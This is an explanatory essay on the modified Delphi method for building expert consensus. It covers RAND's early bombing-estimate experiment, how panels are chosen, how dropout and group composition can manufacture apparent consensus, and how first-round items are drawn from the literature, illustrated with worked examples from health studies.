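# The modified Delphi method: how expert panels are brought to consensus and how far the result can be trusted

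## What a Delphi study is and what "modified" changes

The Delphi method pools the judgments of experts by questionnaire. A study team puts the same questions to a chosen panel at least twice, and before each repeat it shows the panellists a summary of the group's previous answers. Researchers use the method when data can't settle a question, or can't settle it soon enough. Health researchers use it most, for treatment guidelines, training curricula and lists of research priorities, and most of the evidence on how it works comes from their field too.

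Suppose a study team wants to know whether stroke specialists agree about a rule for hospital wards. It writes one statement: every patient admitted with a stroke should have a swallowing test before eating or drinking. (A stroke can weaken the throat, and food that goes down the wrong way can cause pneumonia.) The statement is an item; a real questionnaire usually has many. Seven specialists, the panellists, rate it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), each working alone. One such pass through the items is a round. Here are some invented ratings:

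| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Round two | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. In round one it is 6. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the first and third quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half of the ratings. Here the quartiles are 4 and 8, so the IQR is 4. A small IQR means that the middle half of the panel gave similar ratings.

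After round one, the study team sends every panellist the median, the quartiles and the anonymised written comments. Panellist E has pointed out that a nurse can do the test in a few minutes, and panellist A has objected that many wards have nobody trained to do it at night. Sending this material back is called controlled feedback, because the study team controls what goes into it. The panellists then rate the item again. B and C raise their ratings from 4 to 6, D goes from 6 to 7, the other four keep their ratings, and the IQR falls from 4 to 2.

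Whether the panel has now reached consensus depends on a rule that the study team has to choose. Panellist A still gives the item a 2, and nobody has answered the objection about night staff. The median and IQR don't show either of these facts. They would still be 7 and 2 if A had moved up to 5.

### The bombing experiment at RAND

The RAND Corporation, a research institute founded in 1948 to advise the US Air Force, dates its development of the Delphi method to the late 1940s and early 1950s. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* says the method is named after the Greek oracle whom kings and generals consulted about the future.

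The best-known early trial was about nuclear war. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician, and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The details here come from a journalist's history of the institute, heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Four of the experts were economists; the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, a hundredfold difference. After further questionnaires, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, a little over a twofold difference (the article once gives the upper figure as 367).

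The original report, from November 1951, stayed secret for about ten years. RAND released an abridged version, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, in the early 1960s, and Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published it in the journal *Management Science*. They wrote that the method's aim was "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (2023) describes their article as the first on Delphi in a peer-reviewed journal.

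How to interpret the narrowing depends on what happened between the questionnaires. *Quantification and Utilization of Subjectively Determined Data* (Haynes, 1966), a master's thesis in computer science, described the RAND procedure while it was still fairly new. The study team asked each expert for an answer, the reasoning behind it, the factors they thought relevant, their estimates of those factors, and the kind of data that would help them reach a better answer. The team then sent the experts data that one of them had requested, or factors that one of them had raised. To avoid biasing the experts, it tried to conceal their answers from one another.

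That is quite different from the feedback in the swallowing example, where every panellist could see the group's median. If the bombing experiment followed the procedure that Haynes described, its estimates probably converged because the experts came to reason from the same factors, not because they could see the median. But this is a guess about seven people and one question. RAND had no second panel that answered the question again without feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shared factors from the effect of reconsidering the question. Nobody has been able to check the answer either. Haynes called the first trial a success because the opinions converged, but added that in later experiments they had not always converged towards the truth. Researchers have since studied this problem directly by testing the accuracy of panels' answers.

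### The four usual features

Most descriptions of the method name the same four features. *Ideometrics*, a survey of techniques for generating and ranking ideas, lists them as repeated questionnaires, anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical synthesis of the answers. Anonymity means that panellists don't know who gave which answer. The study team normally does know, since it has to send each panellist the next questionnaire. The statistical synthesis, or statistical group response, means that a number represents the group's view, so nobody has to negotiate a joint text. In early practice the number was usually the median. Eisbernd, a US Air Force major, wrote in *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* (1974) that users of the method took the median of the last round as the group's judgment.

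The count of four is a convention. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, counted three because he treated the repeated rounds as part of controlled feedback. He also described the feedback as usually a statistical summary of the previous round, which the earlier procedure had kept from the panel. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, set out a version with four questionnaires in which the study team invited anyone whose answer fell outside the IQR to defend or reconsider that answer. In the swallowing example, the team would ask A, who answered 2, and G, who answered 9, to do this, but not the panellists who answered between 4 and 8.

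The criteria researchers use to decide whether a study counts as a Delphi show which features they consider essential. For their review of published studies, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) required a survey of several people with specialised knowledge, at least two rounds (or at least two chances to respond), and feedback of interim results to which the panellists could react. They did not require anonymity, and participants met in 16% of the studies they included.

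These features distinguish a Delphi study from two things it is easily mistaken for. One is an ordinary survey. A pollster who draws a random sample can estimate what a population thinks, with a margin of error. A Delphi team picks its panel by hand, and as Schifano and Niederberger point out, the result is not claimed to be statistically representative. If 80% of a panel of cardiologists endorse an item, it doesn't follow that about 80% of all cardiologists would. A one-off survey of experts has the same limit and also lacks the feedback. It records opinions "without letting them meet each other", as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) puts it.

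The other is the nominal group technique, a structured meeting. The participants write down ideas on their own, present them in turn, discuss them, and then vote or rank in private, though by then everyone has heard who argued for what. It takes an afternoon, while a Delphi study often takes months. The choice between writing and meeting goes back to the method's early years. In the 1960s the Honeywell Corporation used a procedure called PATTERN to rank possible space projects. Its developers encouraged the judges to argue face to face because they thought it helped opinions converge. Haynes listed as one of the problems with PATTERN that domineering personalities could force this convergence. Some later designs mix the two approaches. The RAND/UCLA method, for example, puts a meeting between two rounds of private ratings.

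### Who supplies the items

In a classic Delphi, the first round asks open questions, and the panel's answers become the items it later rates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used this design to find out which questions and methods researchers should prioritise when forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. The experts, who mainly had experience in economics or technology forecasting, first answered four open questions at any length. They then rated the resulting topics for importance and feasibility.

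In a modified Delphi, in the narrow sense, the first round presents finished items, usually drawn from a literature review, as in the swallowing example. Some authors call this a "reactive Delphi" because the panellists react to someone else's list. The study team saves a round, doesn't have to summarise pages of free text, and can compare the ratings from rounds one and two directly.

The drawback is that the panel can agree only on what the study team thought to ask. Suppose the stroke specialists believe that the main problem on their wards is a shortage of trained night staff. In a classic Delphi, they would probably raise this in round one, and it would become an item of its own. In the modified version, it would appear only as a comment under another item, if at all. Many study teams reduce this limitation by letting panellists use comments to reword items or propose new ones, but the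 panellists still start from a list they didn't write.

The bombing experiment fits neither description well. The study team chose the quantity to be estimated and, if Haynes's account of the procedure holds for that first trial, the experts supplied the factors that went into the estimate.

### From estimates to recommendations

RAND developed the Delphi method for military forecasting, and it has since been modified many times (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). A few of the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger collected still forecast something, such as future needs for health care. The others sought agreement on recommendations for diagnosis and treatment, definitions, measuring instruments or curriculum content. About three quarters of the studies dealt with clinical care or with health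 services and public health, and most of the rest with medical education.

Eisbernd had already distinguished factual judgments from value judgments. A forecast is a factual judgment, and people can check it when the forecast date arrives, however much opinion went into it. A value judgment appraises something by criteria that are themselves open to question. Two experts who know all the same facts can still rank two goals differently because they weigh the criteria differently. Eisbernd gives the example of setting priorities, where many criteria partly conflict.

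Most recommendations combine a factual claim with a judgment. "Every patient admitted with a stroke should have a swallowing test before eating or drinking" assumes that the test prevents pneumonia, which a clinical trial could check. It also rests on a judgment that the benefit is worth the nurses' time, given their other work. No later event will confirm that judgment the way a count of installed machines can confirm a sales forecast. A single rating from 1 to 9 doesn't separate the two, so a panellist who doubts the test works and one who thinks the ward can't spare the staff may both put down a 4.

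When a panel forecasts a quantity, agreement is a means to an accurate answer and errors eventually show, but when a panel makes a recommendation, its agreement is often the only result. Khodyakov and colleagues observe that people use group consensus reached in this way as a form of evidence. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* takes the much more restrictive view that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". That seems right about what the ratings establish on their own. To conclude that wards should follow a recommendation, a reader also needs a reason to think that these specialists, asked in this way, tend to agree on things that are true. A track record can provide that reason for a forecast, but for a recommendation it usually has to come from elsewhere, such as trial results on the factual part.

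### What authors mean by "modified"

So far "modified" has meant a closed first round, but published studies use the word much more loosely. Schifano and Niederberger have the best figures on this. They started from 7,044 Delphi studies that a German-speaking network of researchers had gathered from four databases. They selected publications from January 2018 to April 2021, in English or German, with "Delphi" in the title and both "health" and "consensus" in the title or abstract. Of the resulting 538 papers, they first dropped 48, mostly because these weren't original reports of a Delphi study. In 194 of the remaining 490, it was unclear either whether the study had the basic features of a Delphi or how it had defined consensus. The final review included 287 studies. Schifano sorted all of them by categories covering the panel, the questionnaire, the rounds and the feedback. The two researchers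 and colleagues from the network had tested these categories on samples of about a tenth of the studies.

The review's percentages describe the better-reported part of the field, because papers that left out essential details had already been excluded. They also depend on one person's reading of what other people chose to report.

Of the 287 studies, 122 (43%) were described as modified, but the reasons given had no single idea in common. Some studies had used closed questions in the first round. Some had brought the panellists together for a meeting or combined the questionnaires with group discussion. In others, the stated modification was that the panellists never met, although they didn't meet in RAND's original method either. Another reason was the collection of qualitative data, although a classic first round, with its open questions, produces little else. Some studies were called modified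 because they were done online, as were 80% of all the studies in the review. Others had fixed the number of rounds in advance, and some gave no reason.

The other 57% are no more uniform. Schifano and Niederberger counted a study as classic if its authors called it classic or simply didn't call it modified. The 57% can therefore include studies with a closed first round, so it isn't an estimate of how many panels wrote their own items. An earlier review they cite, by Boulkedid and colleagues, found that in more than half of 80 studies that chose healthcare quality indicators, the authors called their method modified. The difference between the two figures may reflect the subject matter or only labelling habits.

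"Modified" is vague partly because Delphi never had one fixed design. Dalkey's *Delphi* applies the name to "a set of procedures", and within about fifteen years RAND's own researchers went from hiding the group's answers to feeding them back as statistics. A reader who sees "modified" in an abstract learns only that the researchers changed something. The narrow sense, in which the first round uses ready-made items, is useful because anyone can check it against the first questionnaire.

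## Choosing the panel and losing panellists between rounds

The study team picks the experts who receive the first questionnaire, but no standard defines who counts as an expert. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists criteria that teams have used: a high level of education, years of practice, a peer-reviewed publication, membership of a professional association, and even being in the researcher's own network. In rare-disease research, according to *Methodological Review on Delphi Technique*, the most common criteria are a seat on a professional board, at least two years of clinical experience, work on treatment guidelines, and recent papers in high-ranking journals. Most of these criteria measure standing as much as knowledge, so a nurse who has tested the swallowing of hundreds of stroke patients might meet only one of them.

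Some teams also count experience of an illness as expertise. About a quarter of the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed had patients or other affected people on the panel. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, Helmer, who helped run the bombing experiment, thought that "extreme specialists" might not make the best panellists and preferred people with broad expertise who could see the bigger picture.

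### How teams find panellists

Teams used purposive sampling in 78% of the reviewed studies, looking for people with particular characteristics, such as stroke specialists from several kinds of hospital. In 29% they used snowball sampling, where people already approached recommend others. In 12% they put out an open call, for instance through a professional society or on social media. The percentages overlap because many teams combined these methods.

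Guidance on snowballing conflicts. *Methodological Review on Delphi Technique* passes on advice to use purposive sampling instead, to get a professionally varied panel, while Khodyakov and colleagues include snowballing in the mix of recruitment methods they recommend. Both can be right. People tend to nominate colleagues they know and respect, so a panel that grows only by nomination may represent the views of one circle, but adding a few nominations to a list drawn from the literature could bring in good clinicians who don't publish.

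Hardly any team draws its panel at random. A random draw needs a list of the whole population, and there is no list of everyone who understands swallowing tests. It could also miss the people with the most relevant knowledge. But as with the panel of cardiologists earlier, the percentages from a hand-picked panel can't be generalised to the field. Suppose 14 of 20 panellists agree with an item. If the 20 were a random sample of a large profession, the usual margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the figure for the profession could plausibly be anything from 50% to 90%. Even that wide range isn't justified for a hand-picked panel, because the formula for the margin of error applies only to random samples.

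### Panel size

The median panel in Schifano and Niederberger's review had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last. The averages, 60 and 47, are much higher because a few panels were very large. First rounds ranged from 4 to 1,014 people. Few teams seem to set a target size in advance. Jarrott, Ogletree and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Delphi Methodologies in Aging Research*, found that only 11% of 89 studies specified one.

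*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends between 8 and 23 panellists. The upper figure comes from a 2005 study by Akins and colleagues, who found that results were stable with 23. But they tested this by resampling the answers of only 23 people, all with similar training, so they couldn't tell how a larger or more varied panel would have answered.

Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, had much better data. They used first-round ratings from three international studies, which had 175, 333 and 553 panellists with usable ratings. From each study they drew 1,000 random panels of each size and counted the items whose median exactly matched the full panel's. On average, 67% of the medians matched with 20 panellists, 73% with 30, 81% with 60 and 84% with 80. Doubling the panel from 80 to 160 added only about 3 percentage points.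 They suggest at least 60 to 80 panellists overall, or 20 to 30 in each group if the study deals with groups separately. The second suggestion is weaker, because panels of that size within a single group matched only 64% to 77% of the medians, short of the 80% they call high.

The test is strict, since an item whose median moves from 8 to 9 counts as a mismatch, though most consensus rules would treat the two the same. Even so, a panel of the usual size, around 30, seems small enough for chance in who is selected to affect a fair number of items.

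Larger panels appear to give similar results when repeated. Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021) split 376 invited people at random into two panels for an experiment on dropout, *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*. The 122 people who answered the first questionnaire in one panel and the 110 who answered it in the other gave very similar average ratings. But both panels came from one pool of invited people, as did each of Manyara's resampled panels. A team with different contacts would start from a different pool, and adding more people from the same pool can't correct for that.

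### When one group outnumbers another

Suppose 90% of doctors and 30% of patients think that every trial of a drug should measure a certain blood marker. The consensus rule asks for 75% of the panel. The result then depends on whom the team invited:

| Doctors | Patients | Doctors who agree | Patients who agree | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 27 | 3 | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
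| 10 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The item passes only in the top row, although opinion within each group is the same in every row. The panel's percentage is the average of the groups' percentages, weighted by group size, so the largest group has the most influence on it.

Schifano and Niederberger report that mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer items than uniform ones, and the same arithmetic helps to explain why. Thirty doctors alone would have accepted the blood marker with 90% agreement, and each patient added to the panel is likely to lower that figure. Across a long list of items, a varied panel is more likely to include a group that objects to some of them. Methodologists still recommend varied panels because they bring in more perspectives. The share of items agreed is therefore a poor measure of a study's quality, since a team can raise it by recruiting people who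 think alike.

One remedy is to recruit equal numbers from each group. In *Emergency care competencies for non–emergency medicine specialists in Japan* (2026), 24 emergency specialists and 24 other specialists completed the first round, and 21 of the emergency specialists and 20 of the others completed the third. Recruiting equal numbers is still a choice about how much each group's opinion counts, but readers can see that choice. Another remedy is to apply the consensus rule to each group separately. The plan in *A protocol for the development of core outcome sets for effectiveness trials*, on kidney cancer, accepts an outcome only if at least 70% of each group rate it 7 to 9 and no more than 15% of each group rate it 1 to 3. Under that rule, the blood marker fails however many doctors the team invites. The drawback is that even a small group can veto an outcome, and in a group of ten, one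 person can change the group's percentage by 10 points. Some teams also show panellists separate feedback for each group.

### Who accepts the invitation, and who pays

A team chooses whom to invite, but people with a strong interest in the topic are more likely to join and to stay. For *Towards reporting guidelines of research using whole-body vibration*, a study on exercise and treatment with vibrating platforms, the team invited 136 experts. Only 56 started the first questionnaire and 51 finished it. Some of the others may have thought the guidelines irrelevant, or may never have seen the email. Nobody asked them, so the effect of their absence on the result is unknown. The same problem occurs outside health research. In *The adoption of precision agriculture enabling technologies in Swiss outdoor vegetable production*, about half of the experts contacted were willing to take part without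 pay, and the researchers acknowledged that this could bias the sample towards motivated experts.

Patients who join a panel also select themselves. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, warns that members of patient organisations may differ from other patients in age, income or ethnicity, and that people who answer calls on social media may represent only a narrow range of patients.

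Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because the people with something to gain often know the most. A surgeon who performs an operation knows its complications well and also earns a living from it. Khodyakov and colleagues advise study teams to consider such conflicts when choosing the panel and to keep their own members off it. They note that clinical panels commonly include specialists who perform a procedure, related specialists who don't, and primary care doctors. This mix doesn't remove anyone's interest, but it should keep people who share the same interest from filling the panel.

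A sponsor can also affect the result less directly, such as by funding a team whose views it likes and letting that team pick the panel and write the items. Schifano and Niederberger name sponsors among the possible influences that researchers have not yet properly examined in Delphi studies. Without such research, readers can learn from a disclosure statement that an interest exists, but not how much it mattered.

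### How dropout can produce consensus

In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 panellists agree with an item, which is 70% and short of the required 75%. Suppose three of the six dissenters leave before the next round and the remaining 17 panellists repeat their ratings. Agreement rises to 14 of 17, or 82%, and the item passes although nobody has changed their mind.

Two departures would have been enough, since 14 of 18 is 78%. If three of the panellists who agreed had left instead, agreement would have dropped to 11 of 17, or 65%. The result therefore depends on who leaves, which the response rate doesn't show. A study that keeps 17 of its 20 panellists has a response rate of 85% whichever three leave, and most teams would be happy to report that rate.

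It is ordinary for a Delphi panel to lose some members between rounds. *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates* (Gargon, Crew and colleagues, 2019) examined 31 Delphi studies that had developed core outcome sets, which list the minimum results every trial in a field should measure. Between 45% and 100% of the people invited to the second round completed it, and in 25 of the studies about 80% or more did. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports losses ranging from 0% to 92% in classic Delphi studies.

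### Do dissenters leave more often?

Gargon and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may drop out, making consensus look stronger than it is. They didn't compare the opinions of those who left with those of the people who stayed, so their figures show only how large this effect could be.

Some study teams have checked whether the panellists who left had rated items differently from those who stayed. In *Development of a standardised set of metrics for monitoring site performance*, a study on the management of clinical trials, 277 people completed the first round and 211 the third, and the team found no evidence of a difference. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, only 38 of 74 panellists returned for the second round, and the leavers' first-round ratings didn't differ significantly from the others'. But with fewer than 40 people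 in each group and a very strict threshold for significance, that test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Comparing average scores can also miss differences between panellists who leave and those who stay. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* calculated each panellist's average first-round score and plotted the averages of leavers and stayers within each group. This would identify people who rate everything low, but not someone who gives a 3 where the group gives a 9 and a 9 where the group gives a 3, because that person's average is the same as the group's. A better check would measure how far each person's rating is from the group's on each item.

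In one study, *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification for a Salutogenic Approach*, the 12 midwives who didn't return after the first round had a lower opinion of the quality of the care delivered than those who stayed (an average of 2.25 against 2.79). This is suggestive, but it concerns a general attitude, not the ratings of the items. The team also compared the two groups on other characteristics, so one difference could be due to chance.

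Panellists who miss a round mostly give mundane reasons. Nine of the 120 panellists in *Beyond the canvas* (2026), a study on artistic giftedness, missed the second round: five cited lack of time, three cited personal reasons and one cited lack of interest. In a feedback survey for *Wildlife management and conservation in South Africa*, experts who had missed rounds mainly mentioned time, deadlines and technical problems. If these reasons are accurate, dropout should have little to do with opinion, but panellists who dislike where a study seems to be heading may also cite lack of time out of politeness.

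Uneven losses between groups are easier to document. In *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process*, on research into newborn care, 53.9% of parents and former patients dropped out, compared with 47.5% of nurses and allied professionals and 13.7% of doctors and researchers. If the patients in the middle row of the table dropped out at the highest of these rates and the doctors at the lowest, about 9 of the 20 patients and 17 of the 20 doctors would remain, and agreement on the blood marker would rise from 60% to about 69%. This would happen even if opinion did not affect who left within each group.

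Dissenters may not usually leave more often than other panellists, but the checks so far are too few and too crude to be sure. Some study designs make such a check impossible. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* (2026), 14 of 21 panellists continued to the second round, and the team compared the professional profiles of those who left and those who stayed. The later rounds hid panellists' identities even from the team, so it could no longer tell who had left.

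### Keeping panellists, and keeping track of them

The simplest way to reduce dropout is to ask less of panellists. In the analysis by Gargon and colleagues, response rates were 1.4 percentage points lower with ten additional items and 4 points lower with 50 additional panellists. These are associations and may not be causal. Teams with small panels tended to contact people directly, while those with large panels often recruited through a charity's website or a professional body, so personal contact may explain part of the difference by panel size. Going by these numbers, fear of dropout is not a good reason to recruit 30 people when a team could recruit 80.

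Khodyakov and colleagues recommend recruiting more panellists than the study needs, addressing them by name, sending reminders and limiting the number of rounds. They also suggest incentives such as a fee or co-authorship, though a 2021 review they cite found that only 8% of Delphi studies reported using any. This advice rests largely on experience, and it aims to keep up the number of panellists, not specifically to retain those who dissent.

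Boel and colleagues tested a different remedy, letting people come back after missing a round. Their 376 participants were patients with axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and experts on the disease. Half were invited to each new round only if they had completed the previous one, while the rest were invited to every round. None of the participants knew about the experiment. In the third round, 86 of 187 people (46%) answered in the group with conditional invitations, compared with 116 of 189 (61%) in the group invited to every round.

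Both halves selected the same areas of health for trials to measure, except that the half with open invitations also selected symptoms outside the muscles and skeleton. If dropout had been creating false consensus, the shrinking half should have agreed on more areas, but it agreed on one fewer, which is mildly reassuring. However, the researchers ran no significance tests and didn't examine whether the people who left had been dissenters, and the list had only 12 areas. Their conclusion that the invitation policy doesn't influence the result is too strong for one experiment of this size.

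Open invitations also have drawbacks. In the half that used them, 38 people answered only one round, so they never reconsidered a rating. Anyone who joined late saw the group's scores before giving a first opinion. Boel and colleagues still prefer open invitations, which seems reasonable when the alternative is losing those people entirely.

Studies differ on whom to invite to later rounds. The plan in *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists* (2026) invites only people who completed the previous round. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, an earlier protocol, invites the whole panel to the second round to reduce the chance of false consensus. Its team also plans to check whether counting only the people who answered both rounds would change which items are chosen.

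Any team that can link its panellists' answers across rounds can do this with almost no extra work. In the example with 20 panellists, agreement among the 17 who stayed was already 82% in round one. If that figure were printed beside the full panel's 70%, readers could see that the whole rise came from the three departures.

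## Drawing the first-round items from the literature

To write the first questionnaire of a modified Delphi, the study team must turn published work into items a panel can rate. A recent study on resuscitation is a good example because it gives a count for almost every step.

When a person's heart stops outside hospital, survival depends heavily on whether a bystander starts chest compressions, and probably on how well they do them. The standard registry template records whether a bystander tried, but not how well they did. In *Development of a quality metric to measure bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, McPherson, McLachlan and colleagues (2026) used a modified Delphi to choose the criteria for a checklist to judge this quality.

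### From a search to a questionnaire

The team searched eight databases and the guidelines of the main resuscitation bodies, limiting the search to work in English from the previous ten years. One researcher extracted the data from the articles that passed screening, and the team sorted the findings into domains such as chest compressions, defibrillators and the bystander's training. It drew up candidate criteria from these findings, keeping some with little evidence so that the panel could decide on them. An advisory group of cardiac arrest survivors, former bystander rescuers and other members of the public added two more. The panel accepted a criterion if at least 75% of members rated it 4 or 5 for importance on a five-point scale.

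| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Search | 7,920 records |
| Screening | 69 articles |
| Sorting | 8 domains |
| First questionnaire | 16 criteria, including 2 from the advisory group |
| Round one (62 panellists) | 11 accepted, 5 undecided, 6 new ones proposed |
| Round two (48 panellists) | 3 of the 6 new ones accepted, 8 criteria undecided |
| Round three (18 panellists, video meeting) | 14 accepted criteria merged into 11, the other 8 dropped |

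Extraction usually turns up the same outcome under several names, so the team has to merge duplicates. *Development of a core outcome set for psychological therapy trials*, which concerns psychiatric wards, started with 152 outcomes from 30 trials and had 43 left after grouping those that differed only in wording. *Obstructive sleep apnea hypopnea syndrome*, the plan for a study of sleep apnoea, sets out a procedure for this step. Two reviewers separately translate each outcome into standard terms, split compound outcomes and delete duplicates. They settle disagreements by discussion, and a steering group, the committee that oversees the study, reviews the result.

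Then the team words the items. Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021), in *'More of an art than a science'?*, warn against leading questions, double negatives and double-barrelled statements. "Patients should have a swallowing test and see a speech therapist" is double-barrelled, and a panellist who agrees with only half of it has no good answer. (How an item's length and position affect the ratings is a matter for the next section.)

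A pilot can catch such faults before the panel sees them. Custer, Scarcella and Stewart (1999), in *The Modified Delphi Technique*, used licensing exams, textbooks, apprenticeship materials and job descriptions to compile a list of 75 skills that plastering contractors need. Experts then checked the questionnaire, and a sample of contractors and policy makers tried it out.

In the resuscitation study, panellists used a comment box to propose six further criteria, and the panel accepted three of them in round two: placement of the defibrillator pads, time to defibrillation and recognition of the cardiac arrest.

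### The case for starting from a list

Teams that use this procedure assume that researchers have already written about the topic and have together mentioned nearly everything worth asking about. If so, an open first round would mostly reproduce what a literature search can find. Skipping it saves a round and spares the panellists the work of composing answers. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* (2026) adds that ready-made items show the experts what kind of answer the team expects, so they stray less from the topic and propose more comparable items of their own.

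Researchers often cite one of a few methods texts for this design. Hsu and Sandford (2007), in *The Delphi Technique*, call a first questionnaire based on an extensive literature review "both an acceptable and a common modification". They also report that Kerlinger, who wrote a textbook on behavioural research, considered a modified Delphi appropriate if basic information about the issue was "available and usable". Kerlinger's remark gives a condition for using the design, not evidence that it works. The condition is also weak, because a topic can have plenty of basic information even when its literature has large gaps.

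Custer and colleagues made the more positive claims that ready-made items typically improve the response to the first round and ground the study in earlier work, but they gave no figures for either. *An Exploration and Confirmation of the Factors Influencing Adoption*, a study of fitness trackers, credits Murry and Hammons with dropping the unstructured first questionnaire to simplify the method. It repeats the two advantages from Custer and colleagues almost word for word, again without figures. A claim cited many times can therefore rest on a few sentences of opinion. Custer and colleagues also warned that inappropriate items can bias panellists and that a poorly developed first list threatens a study's validity.

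### What a search can't find

Iqbal and Pipon-Young (2009), in *The Delphi method*, recommend a two-round Delphi when there is "a clear literature base", but they also describe the technique as particularly useful where research is limited. Both can hold if a literature contains many candidate items but little evidence on which of them matter. Resuscitation is roughly in that position, because researchers have measured many aspects of a bystander's attempt but haven't worked out how to combine them. If a literature also contains few candidate items, searching it gives the panel little to rate.

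Even a large literature can omit things that practitioners find obvious. The resuscitation team read 69 articles, but its list didn't include whether the defibrillator pads were in the right place. That is now one of the 11 points on the checklist only because a panellist suggested it. Neither the team's list nor the panel's proposals included rescue breaths. Perhaps everyone thought them unimportant for untrained bystanders, who often get instructions for compressions alone. The results can't confirm this, because the panel never rated rescue breaths.

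In clinical research, gaps in the literature are unlikely to be random. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) point out in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* that researchers can choose outcomes that suit their own needs over those that matter most to patients or clinicians. A team that builds its list from published trials therefore starts with the outcomes those researchers chose.

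A literature review can miss outcomes that matter to patients. Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, describe a systematic review of 107 studies on pelvic girdle pain, which affects many women during and after pregnancy. The review found 45 distinct outcomes, but the effect on family life was not among them. Women raised it in interviews, and when it was added to a Delphi questionnaire, about 90% of the patients rated it important in the first round.

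### Merging, wording and the study team's discretion

To remove duplicates, someone has to judge whether two items mean the same thing. In the first round of the pelvic pain study, a patient proposed the inability to bond with her child as an outcome. Two members of the team decided that "family life impact" already covered it. Their decision is defensible, but a woman who is worried about bonding with her newborn may not think of this when she rates "family life impact", and readers can no longer tell from the ratings whether she did.

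Splitting a domain into several items matters as much as merging items, because it changes the domain's weight in the total score. The resuscitation team split chest compressions into six criteria, such as rate, depth and hand placement, but kept the number of bystanders as a single criterion. Feedback devices were one of the eight domains, but none of the 16 criteria covered them, possibly because bystanders rarely have such a device. In the final checklist, five of the 11 points are for compression technique. Defibrillator use gets one point because the panel voted in round three to combine three criteria.

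McPherson and colleagues at least left that merger to a vote. *Recommendations for clinical management of excessive daytime sleepiness in obstructive sleep apnoea* (Steier, Bogan and colleagues, 2023) used the same ten experts throughout. Two chaired the study and set its questions, and the other eight drafted the statements from a literature review and their own experience. All ten then voted, and between rounds the drafters could reword, combine or add statements at their discretion. The panel reached consensus on all 32 final statements, which is not surprising, since most of the voters had written some of them. A drug company sponsored the study, and one of its four topics was when to start drug treatment. The experts report that they worked independently of the sponsor, which may well be true, but nobody outside the group voted on what the statements should cover.

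An item's wording can influence the answer even when everyone acts in good faith. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, asked 20 Dutch emergency physicians what every emergency department needs. Before rating need, the panel spent four rounds agreeing on what each item meant. In the first round, support for the team's proposed definitions ranged from 55% to 100%, although all the panellists practised the same specialty.

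Later the team asked whether every department needed access to a plastic surgeon, and only 15% of the panel said no. In response to panellists' comments, the team added the option that a surgeon was unnecessary as long as one was available in the region. Agreement that departments could do without one then rose to 95%. The panellists had also read each other's arguments by then, so the new option may not explain the whole change. Still, if the study had stopped after one round, it would have reported the opposite consensus.

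The study team still has discretion when the first round is open, because it has to turn pages of free text into items, which again means merging and rewording. Another team can at least repeat a literature search, but Schifano and Niederberger found that 62% of the health studies they reviewed didn't report how the team had analysed the answers to open questions.

### Does a ready list save work?

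It is uncertain how much work a ready-made list saves. A proper search takes a lot of work, judging by the 7,920 records on resuscitation, so much of the effort shifts from the panel to the team.

A ready list may not save the panellists much time either. *Critical signs and symptoms for self-assessment in the immediate postnatal period* (2025), a study of warning signs after childbirth, asked its respondents to rate 134 signs in the first round, and answering a few open questions might have been quicker. Gargon and colleagues found slightly lower response rates in studies with more items, so it is also hard to assume that a ready list improves the response.

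Working quickly has a drawback if the panel starts rating items before it agrees on what they mean. Veugelers and colleagues settled the definitions first, and so needed eight rounds and 17 months. They kept all 20 panellists, whom a well-known colleague had recruited by phone, but few teams could count on that.

### Why listed items have an advantage

A panellist can endorse a listed item by choosing a number, but to replace it with a better one, they have to notice what is missing, write it down and get the study team to accept it. *The COMET Handbook* advises teams to decide in advance how they will admit new items, for example by accepting every new suggestion or only those that at least two panellists make. The Dutch team required two similar suggestions for any change to the wording or the answer options. *Consensus-based guidelines for emotional intelligence interventions for first-year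 higher education students* (2026) used "recurring suggestions" to develop new items.

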